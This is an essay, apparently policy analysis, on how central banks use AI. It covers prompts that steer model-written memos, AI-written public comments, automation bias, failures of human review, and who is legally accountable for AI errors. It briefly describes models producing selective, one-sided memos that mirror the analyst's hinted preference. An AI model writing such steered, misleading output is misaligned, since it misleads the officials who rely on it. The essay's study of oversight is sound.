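Suppose a head of supervision is already convinced that the bank with the weak data centre needs a formal order. She asks an analyst for a memo, and the analyst prompts the model: "We are very worried about this bank's management. Is an order necessary?" The first sentence reveals the preferred answer, even though the question itself is neutral. The resulting memo might describe postponed tests as "not completed", mention the successful test only in an annex and dismiss a milder measure in half a sentence.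 Every statement in it could still be true, in which case a citation check that would catch an invented judgment would find nothing wrong.

When an analyst's question hints at her opinion, the model's memo looks like independent support for that opinion, although it partly repeats it. As a hypothetical example, suppose she favors issuing an order, and such orders are justified in half of all cases. If her question is neutral, the model recommends an order in 90% of the justified cases and 20% of the unjustified ones, so an order it recommends has about an 82% chance of being justified. If her question contains the hint, those rates rise to 98% and 70%, and the chance drops to about 58%. The board reads the same recommendation either way and can't tell which question she asked.

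Human analysts also write what their managers want to hear, but a manager usually knows she has made her opinion clear to them. She may not know what the analyst typed into a chatbot. The analyst could attach the question to the memo so that she can see it, and it would be better still to leave her opinion out of the question.

As in legal research, the analyst could also ask the model for a memo arguing against an order. If it is as convincing as the first memo, the analyst can't decide based on the quality of the writing and has to compare the facts. The two memos will often be equally convincing, because models can argue for whichever side they are given, as they did in the persuasion experiments.

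Readers may benefit from a warning that language models can sound confident while presenting an issue selectively. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings of this kind, including one that also told readers which side the model had instructions to argue for. A cover note could similarly say "We asked the tool to make the case for an order", which is more informative than "AI-assisted".

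### Comments and submissions from outside

Central banks also receive AI-written text. When the Federal Reserve Board proposes a regulation, anyone can comment through its website, by email or by post. The Federal Reserve's *Privacy Impact Assessment of Proposals and Public Comments System*, signed in November 2024, explains how the Board handles these comments. People can comment anonymously, and the online form requires only the comment itself. The Board may use AI to remove personal details, identify topics, score sentiment, translate, detect spam and find duplicates or near-duplicates. Staff verify the AI's recommendations and correct them where necessary.

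Searching for near-duplicates works well against form letters, where thousands of people sign the same text, but it may work less well against letters written by AI. A lobby group could have a model write 5,000 letters that make the same argument in different words, some as a worried saver and others as a small-business owner. The letters might not be similar enough for the software to group them, and the sentiment score could then count each as a separate opinion.

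The best safeguard is the Federal Reserve's stated practice of having staff read every comment in full. But reading 5,000 letters at three minutes each would take 250 hours, and staff with that much to read might rely more on the software's summaries.

The privacy assessment lists no tool for recognising AI-written comments, which may be sensible because Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as error-prone. AI authorship is no reason to ignore a comment. A small bank without a legal department may have a good point about a rule's cost but need help expressing it. A consultation isn't a vote, so staff can treat 5,000 versions of one argument as one argument and focus on whether it is right. If a comment relies on facts, such as the cost of new software, they can ask for the data. According to the assessment, the system relies on commenters to provide accurate information, so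 someone has to check any figure that would influence the final rule.

Submissions from supervised firms raise the same problem. After a failed recovery test, a bank has to explain what went wrong and how it will fix it. A thorough, specific plan used to suggest that the bank's managers understood the failure, because it was difficult to write one otherwise. Now a model can produce such a plan from the supervisor's letter and a few public guidelines, and it will address every point in the right order.

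Supervisors can adapt as the employers on Freelancer.com did, by relying on evidence that is harder to fake. They could ask the managers to explain the plan in a meeting, watch the next recovery test or compare the plan with invoices for the new equipment. The bank's reputation would be less useful, since a good record may be why nobody noticed the weakness earlier.

Using another AI tool to pick the strongest submissions would not solve the problem. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined ChatGPT's quality scores for 99,277 journal articles in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* In many subjects, ChatGPT's scores were more closely related to the length and complexity of abstracts than experts' scores were. A central bank that ranked submissions this way might put long, complicated ones first.

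### Are specialists harder to persuade?

Most of the persuasion experiments tested members of the public, usually on politics. A supervisor who has inspected a bank knows far more about it than a survey participant knows about tax policy, and she has the test logs in front of her. She also has a professional duty to get the answer right. The experiments therefore don't establish that a memo would shift her opinion by ten points.

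Some evidence supports this objection. Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at about 28,000 expert reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and found that, among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing received lower scores. Experienced employers on Freelancer.com adjusted more than inexperienced ones. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

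Knowledge reduced the lead but didn't eliminate it. The economists who preferred the edited papers were also specialists reading work in their own field. They lacked time, as many senior officials do, and having the sources at hand doesn't help a reader who has no time to open them. Automation bias may add to the problem if officials know that a tool has usually been right. A board member who has spent twenty years on credit risk may also read a memo about data centres much as a lay reader would.

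None of these experiments gave central bank officials AI-written memos on their own files, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. But the Bayes example applies even to officials who are never swayed by good prose, because good prose no longer helps them tell sound memos from unsound ones.

A central bank could test how polished writing affects its own staff by copying the design that Feld and colleagues used. It would plant a few errors in real findings, then give half the reviewers rough notes and the other half a version that a language model has polished without changing the content. If the second group finds fewer of the errors, the polished memos need more review time than they get now.

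## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Extra review time helps only if reviewers use it to find errors, which experiments suggest they often miss. Whether adding a person improves a decision also depends on how well the person and the AI would each do alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Judged only on measured performance, using just the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

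People helped most when they were already good at the task. In one experiment, people classified bird photos correctly 81% of the time and an AI model 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% and the AI 73%, but together they got 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. An inspector who knows data centres may therefore improve an AI-drafted finding, while a generalist who edits it after her could make it worse.

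These experiments used AI that is now old, and about 85% of the results come from tasks with a fixed set of options. For open-ended tasks such as writing, combining people and AI produced a small gain (0.19 standard deviations), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people may prefer human judgment even when clear evidence shows that the algorithm is more accurate (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The same supervisor can make both mistakes, approving a false finding that looks routine and deleting a correct one that she dislikes.

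When errors are rare, reviewers have a rational reason to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts using lookups that took three minutes each. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and missing an error meant losing ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. At an error rate of 2%, it would take 27 minutes to save an average of 12.

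The result depends on how much work an error causes. If a false finding in a supervisory order led to 200 hours of litigation, a full check would save time on average at any error rate above about 0.2%. But other people would handle the litigation, while the analyst spends 27 minutes on the check, so she may stop checking long before the central bank would want her to.

Time pressure is another cause, although the evidence on it is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched from their first answer to the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. Older studies cited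 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on decision aids.

People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An inspector who would have rated a weakness "moderate" may settle on "fairly severe" if the AI draft calls it "severe". The draft can also change what she pays attention to. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public unknowingly gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing an algorithm's risk score.

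Finally, disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. An official might need an afternoon to explain why she rejected a finding, which is far more work than correcting an annotation.

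### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

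| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't predict error rates in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and the researchers made it wrong unusually often. The run of ten correct suggestions is realistic, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so a central bank that introduces a tool with a few easy, successful examples may teach its staff to trust it too much.

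*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave a wrong recommendation, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower. The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from military training and how much from the way the academy selects its students. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents with more training were also much less prone to automation bias, but only 20 residents took part.

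The evidence on language models is less consistent. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians in a randomised trial showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model did well alone, so the physicians apparently failed to use good advice.

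Doctors may also behave differently in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot assisted with consultations. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, but did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's text, but weaker evidence that they would have noticed an error in it.

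AI help doesn't always make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The most useful kind of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. So the help did not noticeably mislead them, but it gave them little protection against the model's mistakes.

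The most relevant experiment for an economics department is *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which gave AI agents opposing personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents' results diverged. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological errors. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.4 passed the two personas' analyses at similar rates.

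The reviewers may have been right each time, because the personas seem to have made different but defensible choices. An economist could check an AI-written study of wage growth, find nothing wrong and still not know that another reasonable choice of sample or control variables would have changed the result. She would learn more by asking for results under several specifications, or by choosing the specification before the agent runs anything.

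### Officials who follow advice selectively

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on algorithms in government and concluded that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight these policies expect of them. Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

Some of Green's evidence comes from systems in actual use. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which increased detention. Green argues that oversight rules therefore create a false sense of security and shift blame to the staff who operate the system. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works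 before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

Green mentions an exception in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence is about tools that predict or score, and he wrote before language models were common in offices. His demand for evidence is reasonable for newer tools too, since a central bank can test its reviewers as easily as it tests its software.

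The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. About a third had no AI help, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

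The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion.

Yet the generic AI shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. They ignored the AI too often to benefit from its predictions but still took on some of its bias. A central bank could see a similar pattern if staff regularly edited AI drafts but kept the evidence the AI had selected. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and calls for clear guidelines on when to override AI. Participants had asked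 for such guidelines in follow-up interviews.

Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits existing beliefs. In one experiment, participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction about a teacher than a human expert's. But they tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's managers might likewise accept a critical AI finding at once and spend an hour checking a favourable one. Her override rate would look acceptable, but she would mostly catch errors that favoured the bank.

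### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers could also get worse over time if AI does the work that taught them what an error looks like. Green cites a classic 1983 argument that automating part of a job can weaken the operator's skills while leaving them the harder parts. Someone who no longer writes inspection findings still has to judge whether an AI-written finding is right, which may be harder than writing it.

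It is less clear whether current AI has caused people to lose skills. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports interviews in which most physicians did not fear losing their autonomy, although loss of skill emerged as a possible risk. It also cites a review suggesting that growing reliance on AI could gradually reduce opportunities to practise diagnosis. The interviews cover physicians' expectations and don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. A central bank could measure this by giving analysts a few cases without AI each year and comparing the results with their earlier work. It would need baseline results from before the tool was introduced, or from new staff who have not used it yet.

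### Review designs that may help

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer has the best experimental support. Green and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) both cite experiments in which this step improved decisions or reduced overreliance. An inspector could write down her own rating and main reasons in ten lines before opening the AI's draft. Doing so would not remove the problem, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also given their own estimates first, but her note would at least show where the AI had changed her mind.

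The evidence for splitting a draft into checkable claims is more indirect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the AI's output easy compared with doing the task alone. A claim linked to one line of a test log should be easier to check than a page of reasoning. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These percentages don't apply to human reviewers, but they show how much a partial check can miss. Splitting the draft also doesn't reveal what it omits.

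Assigning someone to argue against the draft is a plausible safeguard, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives it some indirect support, having found less automation bias among people who had to answer to others for their choices. The challenger should probably also do a small independent analysis, because the reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found little to criticise in analyses with conflicting conclusions.

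In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) seeded ten psychology papers with 100 known errors to see how many AI models and two commercial review tools would find. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This supports using several different checkers, but Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up staff time.

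A central bank could test its human reviewers in the same way, by planting errors in practice papers. If it plants 20 errors and reviewers catch 14, they have caught 70%. If they also find seven real errors, the papers probably contained about ten, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in actual papers. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The bank would need to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before any paper leaves the test.

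The evidence on time pressure supports limiting each reviewer's workload, but the experiments do not show how many papers a day are too many. Tests with planted errors could help find a limit. If a reviewer catches fewer errors after the sixth paper of the day, the seventh should wait or go to someone else.

Override rates are easy to track, but alone they are a poor measure of how well officials review a tool's output. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an official overrides ten. If she catches five of the errors but also rejects five correct recommendations, ten mistakes remain and accuracy is still 95%, even though her override rate matches the tool's error rate. The central bank has to examine a sample of both her overrides and her approvals to find out whether she was right.

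Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes including cases in training where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the AI never hurts a reviewer's career. The effects of these proposals have not been measured, but the second would remove an obvious reason for reviewers to stay silent.

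### The regulators' doubts

Financial regulators have become sceptical too. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than human oversight of individual outputs, which they saw as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought financial institutions should make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they did before AI. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the FSB, so the attribution to the FSB is less certain than the one to the Bank of England.

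Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking forum on 30 June that depending on a person to approve everything an AI agent does "is unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Agentic AI may require regulatory reform, BOE’s Breeden says*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she was discussing software agents that buy goods or trade in financial markets. CNA adds that the Financial Stability Board had called for tighter safeguards earlier that month because such agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

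Breeden's point is hard to dispute for an agent that trades faster than anyone can read, but it has little bearing on a supervisory order that takes weeks to prepare. The criticism reported in May is broader because it covers any generative AI output that a person is supposed to check. The experiments partly support that criticism, since they show that a reviewer at the end of a process often misses errors, but they do not show that removing the reviewer would be safer.

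Banks and insurers had expressed similar doubts at roundtables in late 2025. The Bank of England's summary (2026) reports that the use of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. These firms would also save money if they had to review fewer outputs. However, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a June workshop of its forum with industry still listed a human in the loop as a useful feature, together with adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

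Making someone responsible for the process is compatible with checking individual outputs. A manager who answers for the whole inspection report has good reason to find out which checks catch errors, and to stop relying on those that don't.

### When the model is usually right

A harder objection is that human overrides may lower accuracy as models improve. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly changes a share f of its correct answers. Accuracy after review is:

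(1 − e)(1 − f) + e × c

If the model gets 10% of answers wrong (e), and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors (c) but wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers (f), review raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. If the model improves until e = 2% and the reviewer's c and f stay the same, review lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.3%, because there are far fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change.

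*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When people and AI have mostly different information, even imperfect people benefit from AI advice, but a sufficiently good AI alone outperforms people who use it. One reason is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when it is based on information the person already has. For example, an inspector who has read a test log may feel twice as sure when the AI's answer matches hers, even though it is based on the same log.

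The calculation is a weaker argument against the kind of checking that a central bank needs most. It assumes that reviewers weigh their own opinion against the model's, but an analyst who opens the test log compares a claim with its source. If she may change a factual claim only when she can cite a document that contradicts it, she will make fewer correct answers wrong. With f at 0.5% instead of 5%, reviewing the better model's answers raises accuracy from 98% to about 98.7%.

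Average accuracy is also a poor guide to when people are most useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the model correctly answered only 46 of the 122 low-confidence questions. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people outperformed the AI, so human judgment is more likely to help on questions the model handles badly, such as those about a new payment technology or a regulation that no court has interpreted.

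Many central bank decisions cannot be checked against a correct answer. A vote on interest rates, for example, depends partly on how much unemployment the committee will accept to bring inflation down, so nobody can mark it correct on the day. There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep such decisions human. But the objection does provide a fair test for factual findings. If sampled cases show that reviewers spoil more correct findings than they fix wrong ones, the central bank should change how they review. Similarly, Green concludes that an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that it trusts only if people override it often.

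## Who answers for the consequences

Even good reviewers miss errors, and someone then has to explain them, pay for them or take the blame. Suppose the ECB orders the bank with the weak data centre to build a second one, at a cost of €40 million. A year later, the bank discovers that an AI-drafted finding counted three postponed recovery tests as failures, and that the supervisors would otherwise have accepted a cheaper repair. The bank wants an explanation and its money back, and journalists want to know who was at fault.

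Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to those entitled to ask. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost or penalty of a wrongful act. Blame is the judgment that someone acted badly and could have done better. These three often fall on different people. A governor may have to explain an error that nobody could reasonably have caught, and a central bank may have to pay for the carelessness of an analyst whose name never becomes public.

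### Who explains, who pays and who is at fault

A sensible division for the order in the example would look like this:

| | Answerability | Liability | Blame is fair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | To the bank, the courts and parliament | Pays any compensation | It set impossible workloads or bought an untested tool |
| Board members | For adopting the order | Depends on their legal immunity | They ignored a warning about the evidence |
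| Reviewing official | To her managers, for what she checked | Depends on her legal immunity | She had the test log and the time but didn't look |
| AI supplier | To the central bank, for how the tool works | Under its contract, often up to a limit | It hid a known fault |

In *AI and Central Banks*, Liu, Gullo and Bechara, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argue that a central bank remains accountable for its decisions even when the fault lies in the AI tool or its data. They compare this with outsourcing, where a bank that hires a cloud provider is still responsible for its core functions. Sanjay Malhotra, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, told commercial banks in August 2026 that "it is the model that decided it" can never be an acceptable answer, according to ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026). He was talking about the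 banks' decisions, but a central bank that supervises them could hardly give them the same excuse for its own.

The supervised bank has no contract with the supplier, so it will probably sue the central bank, which may be able to recover some of its losses under its own contract with the supplier. Liu and colleagues doubt that contract law and tort law (which covers compensation for wrongs outside a contract) could settle liability for AI errors consistently across countries. Under the EU treaties, the ECB itself must compensate for damage that it or its staff cause in performing their duties. But the claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which is difficult where the supervisor had discretion.

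Where liability depends on fault, a court must decide what the organisation should have done differently. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, approaches this by asking which precautions were possible and reasonable. Comparing ten test logs with a draft takes perhaps an hour, which would be hard to call unreasonable before a €40 million order.

### Independence and the duty to explain

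Voters can remove a government at the next election, but not a central bank governor. In the IMF working paper *Legal Protection*, Khan (2018) explains that independence usually includes terms of office longer than the electoral cycle and a ban on outside instructions. These rules protect interest-rate decisions from politicians who want low rates before an election. Khan argues that, in return, a more independent central bank has to be more answerable to the state and society.

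That duty can be formal. The Bank of England's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. If a miss followed from an AI forecast, the governor could explain that the tool underestimated wage growth, but a parliamentary committee would also want to know why the bank trusted the tool. The governor could only answer if the staff had recorded how they tested it and what their other forecasts showed at the time.

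### Which powers a central bank may delegate

In *Meroni*, decided in 1958, the EU's highest court limited the powers that an institution can delegate to another body. The institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that are open to strict review against objective criteria, but not a discretion wide enough to make actual economic policy (judgment quoted in Patrin, 2021). In 2014 the court applied this test to the EU securities regulator's emergency powers over short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (European Law Blog, 2014) explains that the court upheld these powers because precise conditions limited the regulator's discretion and courts could review how it used the powers.

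A language model isn't a legal body and can't formally receive a power, so *Meroni* is only an analogy. *An Introduction to Automated Decision-Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation* (Hofmann, 2021) uses "cyber-delegation" for software that supports or replaces parts of human decision-making in EU law. Counting the recovery tests that took longer than four hours is a clearly defined, repeatable task, but judging whether the weakness is severe enough for an order requires discretion. A board that always adopted the model's severity rating would in practice have delegated that discretion, although no law allowed it. *Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) argues that a legal basis should specify in some detail beforehand what such a system can do.

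English law gives ministers more latitude. In the *Carltona* case, a factory's owners objected that an official had signed the wartime order requisitioning it, although the regulations gave that power to the minister. The court held that the official's act counted as the minister's. This principle still covers an official who uses AI and then makes the decision. It would be a poor justification for software that decides alone, because it depends on the minister being able to choose and question the official, and answering to Parliament for the official's actions.

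*Carltona* also concerns government departments, while a central bank set up by its own statute usually needs that statute to give it the power to delegate. Delegation without that power can go unnoticed for a long time. The Housing Corporation, an English public body, delegated its functions without legal authority for 40 years before Parliament legalised this retroactively in 2006. Software that takes thousands of small decisions a day could create the same problem much faster.

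### Reasons and careful examination

In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university sought an exemption from customs duty for a Japanese electron microscope it had imported. The European Commission refused because it believed an equivalent European instrument existed. It relied on a group of experts whose advice it had always followed, since it had no other source of information. The EU's highest court held that an institution with discretion must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The court found the refusal invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts knew the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope.

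A board that always follows an AI tool because it has no other information would be in much the same position as the Commission. It would need either evidence that the tool is competent for that kind of case, such as test results on similar inspection files, or a competent person who had examined the facts independently.

EU institutions also have a duty to state the reasons for their decisions, and the statement must show the reasoning of "the author of the measure". Suppose the board orders the second data centre because it distrusts the bank's management, and a model then writes a justification about recovery tests. Even if the justification is persuasive and well sourced, it doesn't give the board's reasons, so the bank would be challenging an argument that nobody had relied on.

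If a finding rests on an AI score that nobody can explain, the institution may be unable to give proper reasons for it. Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, lists this among the main risks of automated decisions. Galetta and Hofmann call for detailed reasoning on the information and data used. The courts currently require less detail. A statement of reasons need not cover every relevant point of fact and law, so the ECB would hardly have to mention that a model had corrected the grammar.

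### How courts review a central bank's judgment

In 2012 the ECB announced that it was ready to buy the government bonds of struggling euro countries under certain conditions. Markets calmed, and it never had to use the programme. In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the ECB broad discretion because such a programme requires technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. The court found no manifest error in the ECB's analysis. Since monetary policy is usually controversial, the court required only that the ECB use its expertise and the necessary technical means "with all care and accuracy". According to Verfassungsblog, the court checks the ECB's reasons for consistency but doesn't replace them with its own evaluation.

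The Court of Justice of the European Union was similarly restrained in *Weiss* (2018), which concerned a much larger programme. The ECB had bought about €1.5 trillion of public debt under it by May 2017. The court found the programme proportionate and within the ECB's mandate. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020), disagreed with this restraint. It held that judges may not accept the ECB's positions without closer scrutiny when fundamental interests of member states are at stake.

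A judge looking for manifest errors is unlikely to notice a subtle AI error in a forecast, so internal checking matters more where courts defer. Judges defer to the ECB because of its expertise, so deference becomes harder to justify if a model supplied the analysis and no economist examined it. Before language models were in common use, Hofmann (2018) complained in *Controlling the Powers of the ECB* that weak procedures leave it unclear who wrote a rule and whose expertise went into it.

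The standard of care could also come to favour using AI. If a tool reliably found data errors that economists missed, a court might count it among the "necessary technical means" and consider a central bank careless for not using it. When a dispute is about facts, courts have less room to defer to the central bank on supervisory orders than on monetary policy. For example, a judge without training in economics can see that an order cites ten failed tests when the log records seven.

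### Immunity and good faith

Many countries protect central bank officials from personal lawsuits, because supervisors who could be sued over an order might not issue it. Officials with immunity are protected from liability, and if they are also indemnified, the central bank or the government pays for their legal defence or other costs. The Basel Core Principles, the international standard for banking supervision, require both for actions taken in good faith.

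National laws vary widely. Khan examined the central bank laws of 143 countries and monetary unions and found that 76 mentioned liability and 43 of those explicitly excluded some of it. Only 18 had explicit indemnification rules. In Kosovo, staff had a right to indemnification but had to pay for their own defence until a court cleared them, which could take years.

Three IMF lawyers, Bechara, Gullo and Federica Giordano, warn that these protections "may be strained" if officials rely on AI without meaningful oversight, according to Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks*. The seriousness of the problem depends on the standard in each law. Khan found that 20 laws used good or bad faith, some used gross negligence, and 33 set no standard. Suppose an official approves the €40 million order in three minutes, honestly believing that the AI draft is right. She is probably still protected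 if good faith only means honesty, but she might not be under a gross negligence standard, especially if a colleague had told her that the tool sometimes invents test results.

South Korea is stricter with its rate-setting committee. Members who damage the central bank intentionally or through negligence are personally liable to it, unless they clearly dissented at the meeting. A member who thinks a forecast relies too heavily on an untested model therefore has good reason to have that objection recorded in the minutes.

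Fear of liability could also make officials too willing to follow AI. An official who overrides the tool and is wrong has to defend her own judgment, while one who follows it can point to an approved system. A central bank could counter this by stating that its legal protection covers officials who override AI in good faith.

### Should accountability follow influence?

Legal responsibility mostly depends on who had the authority to decide. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that this is no longer enough. Monetary policy depends on information, and AI that produces forecasts, scenarios or recommendations affects which risks officials consider, even though it does not make the decision. Responsibility can then be spread across models, technical teams and policymakers. She concludes that accountability should include tracing AI's influence back through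 the analysis, and that the central bank should be able to reconstruct how an AI contribution entered the decision and who took responsibility for using it.

An AI tool's influence can be hard to measure, though. Suppose a forecast gives 80% weight to older models that predict 2.1% inflation and 20% to an AI model that predicts 3.1%. The combined forecast is 2.3%, so the AI raised it by 0.2 points. If the AI had also predicted 2.1%, it would have had no effect despite its 20% weight. Staff can measure the effect by recalculating the forecast without the AI. The influence of a tool that picked 50 of 5,000 news reports for economists to read is much harder to measure, because someone would have to read a different selection and see whether the conclusions changed.

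Central banks have used complicated models for decades, but Mustacchi justifies a special rule for AI by the speed, scale and variety of the information it can process. Another difference is that economists can usually trace a conventional forecast to its equations and data, whereas nobody can trace a language model's summary in the same way. Her principle would therefore make as much sense for any older tool whose results staff can't trace, such as a spreadsheet that only a retired colleague understood.

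Mustacchi extends accountability without taking any away from the decision-makers. This keeps a board that followed a bad forecast from blaming the data scientists, which the principle would allow if taken too literally. In the example, the analyst would answer to her managers for checking the test logs, and the board would still answer to outsiders for relying on her work.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

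The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. It seems unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine can't take responsibility itself.

This gap in blame is fairly small when AI only supports decisions, because an error has no effect until someone relies on it. If the reviewing official could have opened the test log, a person could have prevented the harm. But a search tool that passed hundreds of tests might still miss one relevant letter among 40,000, when nobody had reason to suspect that the letter existed. Perhaps no one deserves blame for that, though the central bank is still answerable and has to explain the mistake and correct the order.

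People may also blame someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

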